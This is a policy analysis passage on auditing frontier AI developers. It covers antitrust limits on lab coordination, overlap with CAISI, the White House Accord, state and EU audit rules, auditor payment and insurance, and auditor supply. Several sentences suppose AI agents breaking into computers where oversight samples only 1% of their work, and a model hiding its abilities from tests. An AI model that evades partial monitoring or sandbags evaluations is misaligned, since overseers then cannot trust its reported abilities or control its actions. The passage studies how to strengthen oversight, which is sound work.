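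The case for exempting open models from the tests themselves is weaker. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can restrict access or change the safeguards. Nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the review before release is the last chance to stop it. However, a voluntary American body would have no authority over Chinese developers, and even a rule covering the American market might not stop people from downloading their models.

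### Antitrust risk

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, can punish competitors for agreeing to restrict what they produce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found concern within the leading developers that working together would bring scrutiny from regulators, and Anthropic had asked for guidance on what was allowed. This matters for SAFA because rivals would meet to discuss unreleased products.

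Officials have been reluctant to grant an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern.

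The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies want to do together. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Sharing reports of AI incidents or newly found weaknesses looks similar. Agreements about when to release a model, or how capable it may be, are much closer to the deals that the law forbids. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing protections, including a law on joint research, would only partly cover a coordinated slowdown.

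SAFA's reported functions are mostly on the safer side of that line. Pachocki's common limits are not, and neither is the power Hassabis would give his standards body to coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The companies would be more likely to get approval for shared testing if they asked for it separately.

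Updated guidance could help without a new law. A Lawfare article proposes that the agencies promise to weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research rather than treat it as automatically illegal. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so a state or a competitor shut out by one of SAFA's standards could still sue. Government supervision might have offered more protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed an exchange's fixed commissions, which would normally break antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them.

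### Overlap with CAISI

CAISI already tests unreleased models for the American government, so SAFA could repeat its work. Members of SAFA's working group reportedly disagree about whether SAFA should run tests at all. Some want it to add to CAISI's tests because they doubt that CAISI can keep up on $10 million a year. The group had not decided how to divide the work.

It would be useful for SAFA and CAISI to test some of the same models separately, because different results would give each a reason to look for its own mistakes. But only a government can easily combine tests with classified intelligence. Nguyen and colleagues expect an evaluator with access to every leading developer's unreleased models to become a prime target for spies. They propose that a small group with security clearances use government intelligence to improve the tests, without letting the government write them.

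A well-funded SAFA could also weaken CAISI by competing for the same few specialists and giving Congress an excuse not to pay for a government team. The United States would then depend on the developers for both the models and the tests. Hassabis's original plan would reduce that danger because it includes federal oversight and a role for government laboratories. If SAFA goes ahead without the government, CAISI should at least be able to see SAFA's full results and repeat a sample of its tests.

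## Requirements to hire an outside AI auditor

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might certify auditors, but no developer would have to hire one. In 2026 American governments also began to push for outside audits. The White House obtained promises from six companies, and Illinois passed a law requiring the largest developers to be audited from 2028. Most of the new rules let developers choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

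### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised to control what its models do during training and use, to set up an internal team to check that the controls work, and to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too. Each also promised that a board committee would oversee both the internal and outside checks.

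The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Biden also relied on voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

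On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and announced dates, according to CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

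The auditor therefore arrives a month before the minimum standards. This may not matter much, since an auditor needs a few weeks to get to know a company. The wording of the auditor's task is a bigger weakness. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer plans to review 1% of its agents' work and does so, the control passes, even if the agents are breaking into computers in the other 99%.

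The four commitments do not specify who chooses the auditor, who pays or whether the public sees the report. The White House's statement of 3 December has the companies "hire" an auditor, which suggests they will choose one and usually pay. But either METR, which accepts no fee, or Faculty, which Anthropic pays, could presumably fill the role.

### Audit rules in Illinois, California, Europe and Congress

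| Rule | Who gets an audit | Who hires the auditor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, every year | The developer | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer qualifies if that is later |
| California SB 813 | Any company that wants one | The company, if it wants an audit | State criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 |
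| California AB 1405 | Regulates auditors and does not itself order audits | | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | Published in July 2025 |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress | The largest frontier developers, every six months | The developer, from a list of licensed auditors | Not yet law |

Illinois requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most start-ups are exempt because their revenue is below the threshold given in Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and whether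 its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. One of those obligations is to write a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, so the developer writes part of the standard it is audited against. It must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, and faces civil penalties if it breaks the law.

Illinois requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. That ban presumably covers shares rather than the audit fee, since the law also requires the developer to hire the auditor. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments, a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and a copy goes to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The public will therefore see more of these audits than it does of INPO evaluations.

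California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown the state they can assess AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that hires one gains a little protection in court, because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm.

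An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO must also be independent of the company's management and control. These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but it could still hire a different IVO after a bad one. The threat of losing clients in this way made Gujarat's auditors lenient. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish what it found at a particular company.

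AB 1405 applies to audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out such audits in California, and the public will be able to report misconduct by them, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, which would rule out what happened when a METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing it. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers dropped this requirement, so auditors can apply to the company as soon as the audit is finished.

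The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer appoints the evaluator, and the code does not set up a fund to pay for the work.

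The FRONTIER AI Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would be stricter than any of these. The Commerce Department would license the auditors, who would report to federal officials as well as to the developer. But on 10 September MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled, and Congress was still considering the bill in late October.

### The case for competing private auditors

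Officials usually know less about frontier models than the developers do, and a detailed safety rule can be out of date before it takes effect. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets" as a solution. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve and check it, and developers must buy oversight from one of these bodies. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea through several American bills. (It counts SB 813 among the failures, but a version without the legal shield that Fathom had wanted for developers became law.)

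Private auditors have some advantages over a government evaluator. They can pay market salaries and, as they grow, hire more people without waiting for the next government budget. Several auditors can also try different methods at once, and if one does poor work, the government can withdraw its licence while the others carry on. Connecticut is testing the idea with a pilot that allows up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs).

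Competition improves audits only if the buyers want better ones. A developer about to release a model may prefer a quick, cheap and favourable audit, while the people who would benefit from a tough one aren't the customers. The Institute for Law and AI considers this the main flaw in the licensing schemes. The problem is worse in AI than in accounting because there are so few frontier developers, and an auditor that loses one of six possible clients can't easily replace it.

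Licensing is supposed to prevent this, because an auditor that sells easy passes could lose its licence, but only if the state notices that the passes are too easy. California's agency should be able to spot an undisclosed shareholding or missing records. To spot a lenient judgement in a well-documented report, it would need people who could have done the evaluation themselves, and the scheme's advocates started by assuming that governments have too few such people. The FAA had the same difficulty when it audited Boeing's certification unit.

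*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the body that inspects accounting firms. This would make sensible use of a small public staff, since checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing them all. Lawsuits could also discourage careless work, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft preceding the FRONTIER AI Act would have protected licensed auditors from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Such protection might attract new firms, but losing the licence would then be almost the only penalty for a careless auditor.

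### Assigning the auditor and collecting a levy

The simplest remedy is to let a regulator choose the auditor and make the developer pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, appoint the expert itself, and charge the firm for it. An AI regulator could do the same without creating a fund, but it should also set the fee so that the developer can't use the fee to pressure the auditor.

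Kalkar and colleagues would go further and make companies pay into a pooled fund. A public or non-profit body would decide who qualifies as an independent verification organization (IVO) and inspect a sample of the IVOs' work. A separately governed administrator would collect fees on a sliding scale, then choose and pay the IVO for each job. A developer could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

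To win a job, an IVO would submit a plan stating what it would test and what information it needed. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. It would pay in stages as the IVO completed the work. The fee would not rise if the model did well or if the IVO found more failures, because an auditor paid more for finding faults has a reason to exaggerate them.

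Two other features would be worth copying even without a fund. An IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The repeat evaluations resemble the surprise repeat readings that Gujarat's regulator left out when it adopted the reforms.

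Voluntary funds are easier to start but offer less protection. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the first six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on the company to add more. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, a factory safety agreement, pay for its work on a sliding scale, but brands don't have to sign.

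The main drawback of the compulsory fund is that it depends on many other institutions being in place first. Kalkar and colleagues also want bodies to certify individual evaluators, validate test methods and settle disputes over access, and they acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet or have no mandate for the job. Some of these researchers work for organisations in the evaluation business, which could benefit from such a fund. Choosing evaluators could also be slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so if an administrator took six weeks to choose an evaluator, the model would often be about to be replaced. Assigning an IVO to each developer for a year or two would avoid most of that delay.

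*Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious about payment. It proposes safeguards that could work until someone finds a good alternative to having the company pay. One is a standard contract for all auditors, so that a developer can't choose whichever one accepts the weakest terms. This caution fits the evidence. The best test of assigning auditors is still the Gujarat experiment, which couldn't separate the effect of assignment from that of the other reforms. The PCAOB's levy pays only for supervising auditors, whom companies still choose and pay. There is good reason to expect assigned auditors to be more honest about AI, but little evidence of how much more.

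### Letting insurers pay

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would have to pay victims out of its own capital, so it would have a reason to hire good evaluators and listen to them. It could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, which would prevent the developer from operating.

American car insurers pay for safety testing through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Carmakers don't choose the tests or pay for them. The insurers save money when people buy safer cars, and millions of claims a year show them whether cars with good ratings protect their passengers. Insurers would not get that kind of feedback from AI disasters.

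**Rare losses are hard to price.** Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion. If it happens on average once in 100 years, the fair premium is $10 million a year, and if it happens once in 1,000 years, it is $1 million. Twenty years without a disaster would hardly help the insurer decide which rate is right, since the chance of that is 82% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower. The insurer also couldn't easily tell whether its inspections were reducing the risk.

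**Very large losses exceed the policy limit.** An insurer that has agreed to pay up to $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. The £100 policies on British boilers created the same problem.

**Correlated losses are harder to insure.** If an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $10 million, its claims average $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $180 million in fewer than one year in 100. If all the clients use the same AI model and a single flaw hits them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which it may not have.

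Insurers seem aware of these problems. Some have sought permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI risks. The purchasing rule would create a market for such cover without a general insurance mandate.

Still, an insurer that could lose $500 million has far more at stake than an auditor that could lose a fee. Insurance could work well for smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's network, because insurers would soon have claims to learn from. But it's a poor way to pay for evaluations of whether a model could help someone start a pandemic. Insurance and separately funded evaluations could be combined as they are in nuclear power, where the reactor owners' mutual insurer reads INPO's reports but INPO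 doesn't depend on the insurer to fund its evaluations.

### The supply of auditors

Every scheme needs qualified auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and say it overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Many evaluators know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways, so a second evaluator may repeat the first one's mistakes. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators, so developers also have difficulty telling experts from unqualified consultants.

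Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives some idea of how many people audits would take. Six people working for four months is two person-years. The table applies that figure to the six companies that signed the accord. The assumption that a broad audit takes three times as long is a guess.

| Kind of audit | Full-time evaluators needed for six companies |
|---|---|
| As narrow as Apollo's, once a year | 12 |
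| Three times as broad, once a year | 36 |
| Three times as broad, every six months as in the FRONTIER AI Act | 72 |

METR's 25 technical staff and the testers at Britain's institute are busy with their own work. On these assumptions, the shortage is only dozens of people. But AI companies compete for the same people, and rules against holding shares in an AI company will exclude some people who have worked at one.

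The signatories can probably meet the accord's 31 December deadline, because they only have to hire an auditor by then. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR 33 days after publicly promising embedded evaluators, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce its own agreements. The companies had 93 days from signing the accord, but a company that waited for the 3 December meeting had only 28. A thorough audit of all six companies by early 2027 is much less likely.

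Illinois has allowed more time, and its audits may be easier to staff because accounting firms employ many people who know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures. California expects these firms to take part, since AB 1405 conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules. Accountants could confirm that a developer ran a test before releasing a model, but most could not tell whether the test would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors form consortia or subcontract where they lack expertise. An accounting firm that hired Apollo or METR for the technical questions could check far more than either organization could alone.

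*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and recommends that the leading developers reach the second soon. The second level requires more access to private information and less reliance on what the company says. The top two are not yet feasible, however many auditors there are. Only the highest would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company, so passing a first Illinois audit in 2028 will probably not prove that a developer told the auditor the truth.

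California's rules won't help with those first audits, because the state's criteria for IVOs are due on the day Illinois's requirement begins and its register of auditors opens up to a year later. Developers will have to judge for themselves which auditors are competent, unless somebody tests the auditors first. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which slip simulated cases into an examiner's ordinary work. For AI, a developer or a regulator could plant a dangerous flaw in a model, give the model to auditors, and see which of them found the flaw.
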